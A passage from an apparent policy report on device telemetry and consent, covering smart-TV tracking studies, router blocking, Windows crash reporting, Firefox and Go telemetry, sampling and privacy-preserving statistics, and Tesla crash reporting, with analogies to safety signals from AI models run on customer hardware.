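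Other plaintiffs have followed. Nebraska sued TCL in November 2026, alleging that it sold viewing records to data brokers and advertisers without giving people a meaningful chance to opt out, according to KVSH's *Attorney General Hilgers Files Suit Against TCL For Illegally Spying On Nebraskans* (2026). TCL had told The Verge that ACR comes from the operating system provider or other third-party software, and that users choose at setup whether to turn it on. TechRadar's *Smart TVs study suggests opting out of data tracking doesn't always work* reports that a Portuguese consumer association has asked the courts to investigate LG, which denies spying on viewers.

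Private plaintiffs have had more trouble. In a proposed class action against Sony, a federal judge in California dismissed more than a dozen wiretap and privacy claims as inadequately pleaded but allowed two common-law claims to proceed, according to Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection*. Viewers have gained most from settlements in which makers promise to ask before collecting viewing data. Samsung, LG and Amazon told The Verge that ACR is now off by default.

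### Did the opt-out work?

The settlements do little for users if opting out doesn't stop the tracking, and Anselmi and colleagues were among the first to check whether it does. They tested Samsung and LG televisions in Britain and the United States. Each set reached the internet through a computer that recorded its traffic. Scripts turned the set on, ran one of six viewing situations for an hour and turned it off. The researchers repeated this while logged in and logged out, first with the tracking options accepted and then with them refused. Because the traffic was encrypted, they identified automatic content recognition (ACR) by looking for server names containing "acr" and checking how often the set contacted those servers and whether refusing the options changed this.

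The researchers measured these amounts of data, in kilobytes, for the British sets when users were logged in and had accepted tracking. The Samsung column covers only the server that seemed to receive fingerprints.

| What the television was doing | LG | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Showing its home page | 265 | None recorded |
| Showing a broadcast channel from the antenna | 4,760 | 441 |
| Streaming the maker's own free channels | 263 | 9 |
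| Streaming Netflix or YouTube | 264 | 9 |
| Displaying a laptop or console over an HDMI cable | 4,297 | 205 |
| Mirroring a phone or laptop over Wi-Fi | 266 | 30 |

The HDMI figures are the most surprising. A television used only as a monitor apparently still fingerprints what the laptop or console displays. In the United States, the makers' own free channels also produced heavy traffic. Netflix and YouTube produced little, perhaps because of copyright or because the streaming companies want to keep audience figures to themselves.

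When the researchers opted out, all contact with the ACR servers stopped in both countries. A single setting for viewing information controlled ACR, but to refuse every kind of tracking they had to change eleven settings on the LG and six on the Samsung. They could not refuse the terms of service and privacy policy without losing most of the television's features.

A larger, later study from Northeastern University suggests that result is less general than it seemed. *Watching the Watchers* covered 12 televisions from ten manufacturers, whose eight operating systems run about 95 percent of American smart televisions. The researchers ran 5,943 automated experiments in ten viewing situations, with ACR on and again after opting out. They played controlled content and looked for servers whose traffic changed with it, so they relied less on server names than Anselmi and colleagues had.

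Most of the sets stopped contacting the suspected ACR servers after the opt-out, but the Samsung, Roku and Vizio sets did not, according to The Verge's account of the paper. Traffic from the Samsung set fell but continued, and opting out on the Vizio made no difference. On the Roku set and a TCL set with Roku's software, ACR still applied to Roku's own channel, a limit that TCL mentions in its menus and Roku does not. The Samsung result contradicts the 2024 one, possibly because the two teams tested different models at different times and used different methods to find ACR servers.

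Vizio denied that the remaining traffic was ACR data and described it as routine diagnostic and performance information. That may well be true, but the researchers could not check because the messages were encrypted. An owner who refuses to let the set report on their viewing, then sees it contact the same servers, cannot confirm Vizio's explanation either. Users would be equally unable to check an AI developer's explanation if its safety signals and usage data went to the same server. Separate servers with published names would help, as would a way for users to read the messages before they are sent.

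Dropping the encryption would be a poor way to achieve this. The Northeastern researchers found that a flaw in Vidaa, the system on Hisense, Toshiba and some other televisions, let them receive other people's ACR results. In three hours they collected data from more than a million sets. Each message included an audio fingerprint, the input in use and an identifier that the owner can't reset. Vidaa began requiring a login after the discovery, but the messages were still unencrypted on 4 November 2026.

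### Blocking only the traffic a device doesn't need

An owner who doesn't trust the switches can block particular servers at the router and leave the rest of the connection open. In *Blocking without Breaking*, Mandalari, Dubois and colleagues (2021) tested how much a household could block while its devices still worked. They connected 31 devices, including cameras, light bulbs, smart speakers and television streamers, to a router they controlled. For each device they chose a main function, such as turning on a bulb or asking a speaker for the capital of Italy, and listed every destination the device contacted. Then they blocked the destinations one at a time, running the function at least ten times for each. If the function worked in at least 80 percent of the runs, they classed the destination as non-essential and kept it blocked.

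Of 119 destinations, 62 were non-essential. Sixteen of the 31 devices contacted them, including Amazon's Fire TV, which contacted 11, and a Roku TV, which contacted 8. Every destination run by an unrelated third party, such as an advertising company, was non-essential. The researchers then blocked the non-essential destinations for a week and ran each device's main function once a day. All 217 runs succeeded. The best of the four ordinary blocklists they examined included only six of the 62 destinations.

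So owners can stop much of the reporting and keep a working device, at least if "working" means that it still does its basic job, such as lighting a lamp. But the test can class useful traffic as non-essential. The one non-essential destination for Samsung's smart-home hub had a name beginning "fw-update2", which suggests a server for firmware, the device's built-in software. One of the two for the Philips hub began with "diagnostics". Mandalari and colleagues acknowledge that their method can block firmware updates, and suggest letting the traffic through from time to time. The method would also class safety reports as non-essential, such as a charger's report that it is overheating, because blocking them would have no visible effect on the device.

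Mandalari and colleagues also noted that a maker could defeat such blocking by programming the device to stop working whenever it cannot reach one of its servers, and they knew of no simple defence against this.

### The vacuum that stopped

In 2025 the owner of a robot vacuum concluded that something like this had happened to him. Tom's Hardware's *Manufacturer issues remote kill command to disable smart vacuum* reports that an engineer named Harishankar monitored the traffic from his $300 iLife A11 and saw it constantly sending logs and telemetry to the manufacturer, which he had not agreed to. He blocked the telemetry servers on his network but left the firmware and update servers open. The vacuum worked for a while and then would not turn on. It ran normally at the service centre but failed again after a few days at home. This happened several times until the centre refused to take it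 back.

Harishankar then took the vacuum apart. He found that its debugging interface gave full control of the system without a password, and that the vacuum was building a 3D map of his home. He also found a command in its logs, timestamped at the moment the vacuum had stopped working. When he reversed the command and restarted the vacuum, it ran again.

If the account is accurate, Harishankar showed that the vacuum sent data, that it stopped working some time after he blocked the servers, and that reversing a particular command made it work again. He inferred that somebody or something had issued the command remotely because of the blocking, but left open whether it was "intentional punishment or automated enforcement of 'compliance'". Tom's Hardware went further and wrote that the maker "decided to just kill it altogether". Its article included no comment from iLife.

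The pattern of repairs fits his explanation but doesn't establish it. The technicians both reset the firmware and used a network with nothing blocked, so either change could have fixed the vacuum. A software fault that took a few days to build up, and that a reset cleared, would produce the same pattern. The logged command makes a simple breakdown unlikely, but the vacuum's own software might have generated it after failing to reach a server, by design or through a bug. Harishankar could have narrowed this down by removing the blocks at home and waiting, or by blocking the servers for a second A11. The article describes neither test. The blocking probably contributed to the failure, but it is much less certain that iLife meant to penalise him.

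If the command did come from outside, it probably arrived through one of the connections Harishankar had left open. He had blocked the reports and kept the security updates, as a careful owner should. But a channel that can replace a device's software can also switch the device off, and an owner who learns this has a reason to block the updates too.

One reader commented under the article that a maker might have a safety reason to stop a robot from running without telemetry, since it might be liable for injuries or damage. Another replied that the vacuum could check itself without sending anything. The first reader answered, much as Microsoft had in the Netherlands, that the maker may not know in advance what to check for, and can learn from failures across many ageing machines. That is a reason to collect the data, but not to shut the robot down silently. If iLife had a safety reason, it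 should have explained the problem to the owner, or at least to its own repair technicians.

### What a disconnected device loses

Harishankar eventually got the vacuum running entirely offline, with custom hardware and his own scripts. Most owners cannot do that, but they can easily leave a television off the Wi-Fi. The maker then receives no data from the set and can't tell whether it is broken, in a cupboard or in daily use. If a part begins to overheat, the maker has to wait for somebody to complain. Its estimate of how often a fault occurs may also be wrong if, for example, the people who keep their sets offline use them only as monitors.

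An owner who disconnects a device gives up its security updates. This may be acceptable for a television that is fully offline, because an attacker on the internet can't reach it. Partial blocking can be worse, because a device that stays online but can't reach its update server remains exposed to attack and never receives the repair. The vacuum's unprotected debugging interface would be a risk in that situation. The consent screens that Samsung promised Texas also depend on an update, so a television that has been offline since before the agreement will not have them if its owner reconnects it.

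An AI model running offline on a customer's computer would also miss updates, but disconnecting it would protect people less than disconnecting a television does. The main threat to a television is strangers who reach it over the internet. With an AI model, the harm may come from its user or from the model's own mistakes, and neither requires a connection. If the developer later finds and fixes a flaw in the model's safeguards, the offline copy will still have the flaw, and the developer won't find out if someone exploits it.

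## Crash reports, Firefox and Go: telemetry that depends on agreement

The television makers and Microsoft mostly turned reporting on and left owners to find the setting that turns it off. In other cases the maker asks first and gets data only from the people who agree. Microsoft did this with its crash reports, and Google's engineers eventually did it with the tools for the programming language Go. Mozilla tried to find out how many Firefox users had said no, and learned that many of them objected to being counted. How much a maker can learn from willing users depends heavily on what it wants to know.

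### A crash report that is usually just a label

Windows Error Reporting (WER) is the system behind the box that appeared when a Windows program crashed and asked whether to tell Microsoft. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009), written by people who built WER at Microsoft, describes its first ten years. WER began in 1999, long before the diagnostic data in Windows 10, when the Windows and Office teams combined two tools. One worked out the likely cause of a crash from a copy of the computer's memory, and the other sent a much smaller copy to Microsoft. By 2009, about a billion computers ran the reporting software.

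Complete reports from that many computers would have overwhelmed the programmers, so WER first sends as little as it can. The computer makes a label from the name and version of the program, the component that failed and the exact position in that component's code. Microsoft puts reports with the same label into one group, called a bucket. Ideally, each bucket would contain all the reports of one bug and no others. The exchange then has up to four stages:

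1. The computer sends the label and checks whether Microsoft wants more data.
2. If it does, the computer fetches a list of what to collect.
3. The computer sends the data in a compressed file.
4. The computer signals that it has finished and requests any known fix.

More than 90 percent of reports end at the first stage, because Microsoft already has enough examples of the same crash. By default it tries to collect three memory dumps (copies of the computer's memory) for each bucket every 30 days. The usual dump is small and shows which functions the program was running and which components it had loaded. A programmer who needs more can request the program's entire memory, particular files or system settings from computers that report the same crash later. One team collected 100,000 dumps for a single bucket to find out why its program kept freezing.

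Sending data in stages also protects users, since only the later stages can carry private material. Glerum and colleagues admit that WER can't reliably find and remove personal information in a memory dump. They limited how much memory WER collected, and Microsoft let its staff use the data only to debug and improve programs. WER sent nothing without consent, and every request for consent defaulted to no.

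At work, the employer could overrule the user. An administrator could send the reports to the company's own server, turn them off, or turn them on with no way for the employee to opt out. The Linux Foundation's *Telemetry Data and Open Source* raises the opposite problem, that an employee who clicks "yes" may have no authority to share the employer's data.

WER did not encrypt the first stage, because its engineers believed that a label contained no customer data. But anyone watching the network could read which version of which program had just failed. Dark Reading's *How Windows 'Crash Dumps' Aid Defenders* mentions reports that the US National Security Agency had used WER to get feedback on its attempts to break into computers. An unencrypted label would suit that purpose, since a failed attack often crashes the targeted program. An AI developer that sent short safety signals unencrypted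 would take a similar risk, since an eavesdropper who read that a safeguard was off, for instance, would know which machine to attack.

### What Microsoft learned from the crashes

Before releasing Windows Vista, Microsoft's programmers found and fixed more than 100,000 bugs with tools that analyse code automatically. When test users then ran early versions, Windows Error Reporting (WER) isolated over 5,000 more bugs that the tools had missed, and the programmers fixed those too. Programmers were 4.5 to 5.1 times as likely to fix a bug that WER reported as one that a person reported. Glerum and colleagues point out that people describe what they saw on the screen, while WER records the program's internal state.

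The number of reports could itself help locate a bug. When Microsoft began to receive many reports of crashes in a part of Windows that it considered reliable, it found that 96 percent of the affected computers used another company's driver, a small program that operates a device. The driver's market share was far below 96 percent, so Microsoft contacted the company, which found the bug in its own code.

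In 2007 the reports pointed to a fault in one model of processor. The manufacturer had already found the fault in testing and documented it, but learned that it was common only when Microsoft shared the figures. It immediately issued a fix, and within two days of the release the daily number of reports had fallen to a fifth of its peak. An AI developer could easily be in the same position, knowing from its own tests that a model sometimes gives a certain dangerous answer but not knowing whether customers ever receive it.

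WER also gave users a selfish reason to report, which Vizio's viewers never had. For 47 percent of crashes in the core of Windows, it directed the user to a software update.

Still, many people declined. From measurements on more than 100,000 computers, Glerum and colleagues estimated that Windows XP users submitted 40 to 50 percent of their error reports, and Vista users 70 to 80 percent. Vista let users agree once to all future reports, which almost doubled the opt-in rate. But this consent is less informed, because people who agree in advance have to guess what the reports will contain, whereas people asked after each crash know which document was open.

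People who send reports may also differ from people who don't. During the test phase of an update to Windows XP, nearly 5 percent of crash reports came from computers whose owners had set the processor to run faster than its rated speed. After general release, the figure fell to around 1 percent. Enthusiasts modify their computers in this way and also volunteer to test software.

Microsoft could mostly tolerate this because its engineers needed only a large enough sample of reports. If they overlooked a bug or put it in the wrong bucket, they expected it to stand out later, once they had fixed the more frequent ones. Relying on a sample works as long as the same bugs affect people who report and people who don't.

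### Firefox: counting people who had refused to be counted

In an August blog post, Mozilla (2018) explained that "an unknown portion" of Firefox users sent no telemetry. Some employers installed Firefox with telemetry already off, and some users turned it off themselves. Mozilla believed that the large majority did report, but it had no way to check. It therefore planned to measure its "Telemetry Coverage" by recording whether telemetry was on in a sample of browsers, which had to include those whose users had turned it off.

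The motive was partly commercial. Most of the post concerns new ways to count searches and clicks on advertisements, because Mozilla earns its revenue from searches. People who had opted out also had an interest in the result. The programmer Glyph argues in *Telemetry Is Not Your Enemy* that developers who rely on telemetry learn much more about people who don't mind it than about people who do, so their software gradually serves the second group less well. Brinkmann (2018) recalls in *Mozilla wants to estimate Firefox's Telemetry-off population* that Mozilla had justified removing features from Firefox by pointing to its telemetry. If the data turned out to miss a large share of users, that would be an argument against such decisions.

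According to the engineer Robert Helmer's public work log, *ship Telemetry Coverage SAO update*, Mozilla sent Firefox users an add-on that would run for only 1 percent of them. The add-on sent a message to a separate server with the Firefox version and update channel, the operating system's name and version, and whether telemetry was on. The message contained nothing that identified the user. Before approving the release, a colleague confirmed that a browser with telemetry off did send the message. The colleague also had a "slight concern" that the version number from Linux computers revealed more than Mozilla needed.

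Many users were angry anyway. *Mozilla is still screwing around with privacy in Firefox* (2018), a post on a personal blog, points out that every web request reveals the sender's internet address, whatever the message contains. Users also objected that opting out was almost impossible. They had to open Firefox's advanced configuration page and create a setting called "toolkit.telemetry.coverage.opt-out". Brinkmann notes that Mozilla gave this name in its bug tracker but left it out of its blog post. To opt out in time, a user would have had to follow the bug tracker before the add-on arrived.

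The more basic complaint was that these users had already opted out. They had unticked a box in Firefox's settings that read "Allow Firefox to send technical and interaction data to Mozilla". Helmer's *Data Review for in-tree Telemetry Coverage ping* records that Mozilla's own reviewer later classed the message's contents as "technical data". So Mozilla was counting these users by collecting the kind of data they had told it not to collect.

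Some of Brinkmann's readers saw no problem, provided that the browser sent the message only once and Mozilla kept only the percentage. It is hard to see how the five items could have harmed anyone. But the critics were right that the episode gave users less reason to trust the setting. Users had taken it as a promise, and Mozilla felt free to override it for a purpose it considered good and harmless. A user who learns this has to wonder what else Mozilla might override it for, and will probably trust a firewall more than the checkbox.

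Mozilla might not have needed the new message. Several readers suggested subtracting the number of users who send telemetry from the total number of users, and one asked how Mozilla could know the total. Mozilla had a usable estimate. According to its history of its data collection, it counted Firefox's regular blocklist downloads to estimate how many copies were active each day. The subtraction would have been rough, and it would have combined people who had turned telemetry off with people whose firewall blocked it, but counting both groups is useful for judging coverage because both are missing from the data.

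Mozilla then built the measurement into Firefox itself. The reviewer approved it as on by default for six months, again with its own opt-out. The current documentation, Mozilla's *"coverage" ping*, describes it as off by default and sent at most once per user profile. If Mozilla turns the ping on, however, it still ignores the main telemetry setting. Mozilla does not seem to have published the percentage it set out to find. Since version 136, Firefox has instead counted its users with a separate daily message, and Mozilla's *Manage daily usage ping data collection settings in Firefox* explains how to switch that message off.

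### Go: an open design that still had to ask

In 2023, Google's engineers faced the same choice with Go, an open-source programming language that Google develops with outside contributors. Go's tools, such as the compiler that turns code into a working program, had no telemetry. Russ Cox, the Google engineer who led the project, proposed adding some, with a design that addressed most of the complaints about Windows and Firefox.

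The tools would keep counters on the programmer's computer. Each counter is a name and a number, such as how many times someone ran a command or used a particular option. Some counters also record where in the tool's own code something went wrong. Counters cannot hold the programmer's source code or files.

Most of Go's counters would never leave the computer. According to Go's *Privacy Policy*, the tools upload only counters on a public list, and a new counter has to go through a public proposal before it is added. Windows 10's diagnostic data had no such public process.

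The third part of the design was sampling. Because the project needed only a certain number of reports, each computer would upload only in randomly chosen weeks. Finally, the project would publish the reports it received, so that outsiders could study the same data as Google. A suspicious user could then learn what Google was collecting without capturing network traffic, though capturing it would still be a good way to confirm this.

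Cox wanted all this to be on by default. According to a news report from the time, *Google's Go may add telemetry that's on by default*, the team thought few people would turn it on themselves, which would leave the data with little value. Many Go programmers objected, some because they did not trust Google. In the public discussion about telemetry in Go, one participant doubted that an opt-out system complied with the European Union's data protection law. Another asked what would stop people from sending garbage to the server. Go has no good way to prevent that if its reports carry no identity, and the openness that lets users read a report also makes one easy to forge.

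The Go Blog's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond* says the engineers had hoped their design would be unobtrusive and private enough to be acceptable by default, but changed it to require explicit consent because so many users raised concerns. The project accepted the new version in April 2023. The tools still keep counts on the local computer by default, but they upload nothing until the user types a command or accepts a prompt. Another command stops the local counting.

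The whole design was public, so few of these objections were about anything hidden. Openness made the data easier to trust, but many users still wanted to decide for themselves whether to send it. An AI developer that publishes exactly what its safety signals contain should probably expect the same reaction if it turns them on without asking users.

The team soon found that opt-in data can be sparse and unrepresentative. In October 2023 it added telemetry to gopls, a program that helps code editors understand Go, and about 100 people turned on uploading. Almost none of the data came from Windows computers. The team then began prompting users of Go in VS Code, a popular editor, to opt in. By September 2024 it had shown the prompt to 5 percent of them, and about 1,800 people were reporting each week. The mix of editors they used differed from that in the latest survey of Go programmers, because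 the prompt appeared only in VS Code.

Even so, the reports revealed many bugs. The engineers had placed checks in gopls for conditions they thought could never occur. These checks rarely failed in testing, but many failed among the volunteers. Some of the faults were invisible to users, but others made gopls give slightly wrong suggestions or miss references, which a programmer might find mildly annoying and never report. A new crash counter revealed two bugs when only a handful of people in the sample could use it.

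So Cox's team had been too pessimistic about finding bugs. Its concern about measurement was better founded, because a small, unrepresentative group of volunteers can mislead. The programme was still running in November 2026, and Go's public charts for the week of 5 November include one about people who accepted the telemetry prompt. That chart can include only people who have agreed to upload, so it cannot show how many refused.

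### How many people agree

Few makers publish the share of users who agree to telemetry, and the published figures measure different things.

| Product | What the user did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Windows XP error reports | Agreed to send a report | 40–50% of reports |
| Windows Vista error reports | Could agree once to all reports | 70–80% of reports |
| Ubuntu 18.04 | Left sharing on during setup | 67% of users |
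| Home Assistant | Turned sharing on | Less than 25% of users, by its own estimate |
| Cursor | Turned on privacy mode, which limits storage of code | 50% of users |

Ubuntu is a version of the Linux operating system. Ubuntu's *A first look at desktop metrics* (2018) reports a 67 percent "opt in rate" for sharing data. But according to TechRadar's *Two-thirds of Ubuntu users are happy to give up data on their PC*, the sharing option was on by default. The figure is therefore the share of people who did not refuse, and some of them may have clicked past the option without reading it.

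To calculate such a rate, Ubuntu's maker also had to know how many people declined. Its old reporting tool sent a short message recording the refusal, as Ubuntu's developers explained when they announced a replacement in 2025. Mozilla did something similar, but Ubuntu's message caused less trouble, perhaps because users were answering the question at the time rather than having decided years before. The replacement asks people again instead of carrying over their old answer. It also leaves each report on the computer as readable text for about a week before uploading it, so a user who dislikes the contents can still withdraw consent.

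Home Assistant, which lets people control lights, heating and other devices in their homes, collects analytics only from users who opt in. Home Assistant's *100k analytics* (2021) announced that 100,000 installations were reporting and estimated that four to five times as many existed. The project asked new users during setup but did not press existing ones. By 2026 the number reporting had grown to 661,006, and Home Assistant still estimated that less than a fourth of its users took part. It can't know the true share because the other installations send no data. People who agree to share a little often agree to share more. At one point, almost 79 percent of the reporting installations also shared fuller usage statistics.

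Willison (2025) reports the figure for Cursor, an AI coding tool, which came from the company. Privacy mode concerns how long Cursor keeps a customer's code rather than telemetry, and some employers may require it. Still, the figure suggests that users of AI coding tools change privacy settings far more often than most software makers would expect.

The default clearly has a large effect, but these figures can't show how large, because people who install Linux or automate their homes differ from the average Windows user. An AI developer that asks customers to opt in might reach a quarter of them or, as with the first version of Go's telemetry, about a hundred people.

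### How many reports are enough?

A sample can be surprisingly small if it is random. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of users have turned off a certain safeguard. The number of reports it needs is

n = z² / (4m²)

where m is the margin of error it will accept and z depends on how confident it wants to be. For a margin of one percentage point and 99 percent confidence, m is 0.01 and z is about 2.576, which gives roughly 16,600 reports. *The Magic of Sampling, and its Limitations* (2023), a post that takes several of its examples from work on Go, gives the exact figure as 16,588. At 95 percent confidence, 9,604 would do. The formula assumes the hardest case, in which half the users have turned the safeguard off, so it never gives too few reports.

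The formula does not include the total number of users, so a developer with a hundred million customers needs no more reports than one with a million. This is why Cox could plan for each computer to send no report in most weeks. If Go's 1,800 weekly reports came from a random selection of Go programmers, they would give a margin of error of about three percentage points at 99 percent confidence.

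Rare events need more. Suppose that a dangerous failure occurs once in every 100,000 sessions, where a session is one continuous period of use. The chance that n randomly chosen sessions include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

A 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once requires about 300,000 reports, which is far too few to measure how often it happens. A large developer could collect that many in a day, so rarity is an obstacle mainly for small projects or small samples.

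Both calculations assume that every user or session has the same chance of entering the sample. Opt-in telemetry breaks that assumption, and so does opt-out telemetry if enough people opt out. In an invented example, a developer has a million users, and 10 percent of them send reports. Among those who report, 1 in 10,000 misuses the system. The rate is 1 in 1,000 among the rest, who include most of the users who want to conceal what they do.

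| Illustrative figures | Users who report | Users who don't | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Number who misuse the system | 10 | 900 | 910 |
| Rate of misuse | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |

The reports understate misuse about ninefold. Collecting them for longer does not help, because the developer only becomes more certain of the wrong number. If it had a hundred million users with the same habits, it would receive ten million reports and still understate misuse about ninefold.

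Persuading more people to report can make the estimate worse. Suppose the developer adds a friendly prompt and 600,000 more users agree to report, none of whom misuses the system. Coverage rises from 10 to 70 percent, but the reports now contain 10 cases of misuse among 700,000 people, or 1 in 70,000. The true rate is still about 1 in 1,100, so the estimate has gone from nine times too low to more than sixty times too low.

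Statisticians can often correct a lopsided sample if they know how it is lopsided. *The Magic of Sampling* gives an example with sweets in bags of different sizes, where giving less weight to sweets from the small bag produces the right answer. Go's engineers could do something similar for VS Code, because they know from a separate survey roughly how many programmers use it. No survey supplies the equivalent number for misuse, because few people would admit to it. Mozilla's measurement would not have solved this problem either, because a developer that knew 90 percent of its users don't report would still not know how those users behave.

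A hundred volunteers were valuable to Go because an error in gopls can occur on the computer of anyone who uses the same feature, and one report is enough to show that it exists. If a model gives harmful medical advice by mistake, or a coding agent deletes the wrong folder, volunteers will run into the problem too, and the developer can learn about it from them. Deliberate misuse is different because the person responsible also decides whether to report it.

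### Hiding individual reports in a total

Some people might agree to report if the maker could not read their individual answers. Several methods make this possible, and they suit a developer that wants to know how common something is.

Randomised response, the oldest of these methods, comes from surveys about embarrassing subjects. The computer tosses a virtual coin before answering a yes-or-no question. On heads it sends the true answer. On tails it tosses again and sends "yes" or "no" at random. Suppose 10,000 computers take part and the true answer is "yes" for 3,000 of them. About 1,500 of those send a truthful "yes", and about 2,500 computers send "yes" by chance. The maker receives about 4,000, subtracts the 2,500 it expects from chance and doubles the rest to get about 3,000. But it can't tell whether any particular "yes" is true, so every user can plausibly deny theirs.

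Privacy researchers call the mathematical version of this guarantee differential privacy, and Google and Apple have used refinements of the method in Chrome and on iPhones. The method reduces accuracy, so with these coins the developer needs up to four times as many reports for the same margin of error. The 16,600 reports in the earlier example become about 66,000, which a large company can collect.

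Rare events require many more reports. Suppose that ten million computers take part and 1 in 10,000 has something to report. Those 1,000 true cases add about 500 "yes" answers. But the number of chance "yes" answers typically varies by about 1,400 from one attempt to the next, so the randomness that protects innocent users also hides the true cases, even dangerous ones. To distinguish 1 in 10,000 from zero with reasonable confidence, the developer would need about 300 million reports.

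Another method keeps the total exact by splitting each answer between two organisations. To report a 1, the computer might pick the random number 738, send it to the first organisation and send 263 to the second. The two numbers add up to 1,001, and the system ignores thousands, which leaves 1. Each organisation sees only what looks like a random number. It adds up all the numbers it receives, and when the two combine their sums, they get the true total without having seen anyone's answer. (Real systems use much larger numbers, so that the total doesn't overflow.)

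The user has to trust the two organisations not to compare individual numbers, which is easier if they have no common owner. Someone could also report 500 when only 0 and 1 make sense, so more elaborate versions of the system require each computer to prove that its hidden answer is a permitted one. That blocks some of the garbage that the Go programmer worried about, but it can't detect a false "no". The organisations should publish totals only for large groups, because the total for a group of one is that person's answer.

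WER used a simpler version of the same idea. Once a day, Microsoft's servers counted the labels in their logs for the nine in ten reports that ended at the first stage, and added the counts to the database. For these crashes, Microsoft's programmers needed to know how many computers had crashed in a certain way, but had no reason to know which computers they were.

To stop misuse, a developer often needs reports that it can connect to a particular customer. A total count of incidents can show that somebody is using a model to write malicious software, and perhaps that such use doubled last month, but it doesn't identify the account to suspend or the victim to warn. Yet users have the most reason to refuse reports that the developer can connect to them.

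## Tesla's driver assistance: safety reports from a learned system on customer hardware

Tesla's crash reporting is the closest existing precedent for an AI developer that wants safety signals from a model on customer hardware. After a serious crash, the car sends Tesla a record of what the driver and the software were doing, and Tesla can link the record to that particular car. This is the kind of report that users have most reason to refuse. The software, a driver-assistance system that Tesla called Autopilot until January 2026, runs on a computer in the customer's car and uses neural networks that Tesla trained to recognise lanes, vehicles and other objects in camera images. Since 2021, a US government order has also required Tesla and other makers to report certain crashes.

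Autopilot is a Level 2 system on the industry's scale of automation, which runs from 0 to 5. It steers and controls speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. After a crash, people therefore argue about whether the driver or the software failed, and the car's record may be the best evidence about both.

### What the car records, and when it sends it

*Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) reconstructs one fatal crash from court filings, depositions and interviews. The car had eight cameras, and its Autopilot computer would have kept the last five seconds of video before the air bags deployed. It also kept data about what the software had detected, which an engineer could use to rebuild the scene as the computer had processed it. Tesla stored all this in a proprietary format, so investigators normally needed the company's help to read it.

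The car also sends a copy to Tesla. Philip Koopman, an engineer who reviews self-driving car software, says in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a Tesla "phones home after the crash" with some of its operating data, including whether Autopilot was on.

According to Kushner, US accident investigators told the police that a Tesla with Autopilot sends data after any crash or near-collision. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, later described narrower conditions in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In most cases, Tesla receives crash data only if the impact sets off one of the small explosive charges that inflate the air bags, tighten the seat belts or lift the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. The car also needs a cellular signal and an antenna that has survived the crash.

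Under Tesla's privacy notice, owners have for years been able to turn off certain kinds of data sharing on the car's screen, or ask the company to disconnect the car entirely, which also ends remote software updates. It is less clear whether the on-screen settings stop the upload after a crash. Refusals may not matter much in practice, since NHTSA mentioned coverage and damaged antennas when it explained the gaps in Tesla's data, but not owners who opted out. The record may also be about pedestrians and people in other cars, who have no settings to change.

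### The Standing General Order

NHTSA used to learn late and unevenly about crashes involving driver assistance. In June 2021 it issued the Standing General Order, which requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report crashes above a certain severity. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if the driver or the software switched it off at the last moment.

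NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, requires the maker of a Level 2 system to report a crash if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an air bag in any of the vehicles, or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". Makers and operators of automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, also have to report crashes after which a vehicle needs towing, and many that only damage property.

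The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of the crash. Under the order, a message from the car, a news story, a customer's phone call or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company hasn't checked the facts. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

NHTSA kept the order in 2025, though early that year some people expected the new administration to repeal it. The agency left the basic structure in place but made the duties considerably lighter, as the law firm Sidley explains in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Since 16 June 2025, companies have had five days to report the most serious crashes; the earlier deadline was one day, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Companies also no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, and usually only one company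 has to report each crash. Most of these changes just reduce paperwork, but the longer deadline could lead to lost evidence, because evidence on a car's computer can disappear within days if somebody turns the computer on.

When the order was still due to expire in April 2026, Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, reported that NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule. The 2025 amendment has since extended the order for three years, to April 2028. In 2026 NHTSA applied for the clearance it needs, as a federal agency, to collect information under the amended order. It was still publishing reports under the amended order in May.

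### Why better telemetry produces more reported crashes

In the first figures released under the order, in June 2022, Tesla's cars accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes reported over ten months, or about 70 percent, according to a news report that techyes reproduces. Tesla's share was high partly because it had far more cars with such systems on the road than its rivals, about 826,000 by one estimate. Tesla also learned of crashes from the cars themselves, while other makers typically waited for reports from the field, sometimes for months.

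NHTSA publishes the crash reports on its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, where it warns readers not to treat them as statistically representative of all crashes. It explains that most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and that a maker without good telemetry may not hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Even then, the owner may not mention that the system was on.

In a hypothetical example, two makers' cars each have 500 reportable crashes. The first maker's telemetry detects 450 of them. The second maker has no telemetry and learns of 100 from customers, 60 of whom mention the driver assistance. The published table would show 450 crashes for the first maker and 60 for the second, although both had 500.

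Correcting for the reporting gap would still not be enough to rank the makers. The order doesn't require them to say how many cars they have sold or how far those cars have travelled, so nobody can calculate crashes per mile from the reports alone. If the first maker's cars had driven ten times as far as the second's, its system would be much safer.

The order may discourage good telemetry. A company that receives no data has fewer crashes to report, and NHTSA says a company need not actively gather further details after its first report. Carmakers have other reasons to collect crash data, such as finding faults before they cause lawsuits, so the incentive to avoid collecting it is probably weak for them. It could be stronger for an AI developer that sells software to run on customers' machines, if a law required it to report the incidents it knew about but let it decide how much data to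 collect.

Tesla has mileage data and publishes its own crash rates. For the second quarter of 2024, it reported one crash for every 6.88 million miles driven with Autopilot, according to The Autopian, a car news site. But these rates typically count only crashes that set off an explosive charge, such as the one that inflates an airbag. Comparing them with national statistics that include minor collisions makes Tesla's cars look safer than they are.

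Tesla now says the closest comparison is a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. That is fairer, but Tesla's count still misses severe crashes whose reports never reached the company. The Autopian also describes a peer-reviewed study that found Tesla's revisions to its figures statistically implausible and speculated that the company may be miscounting crashes.

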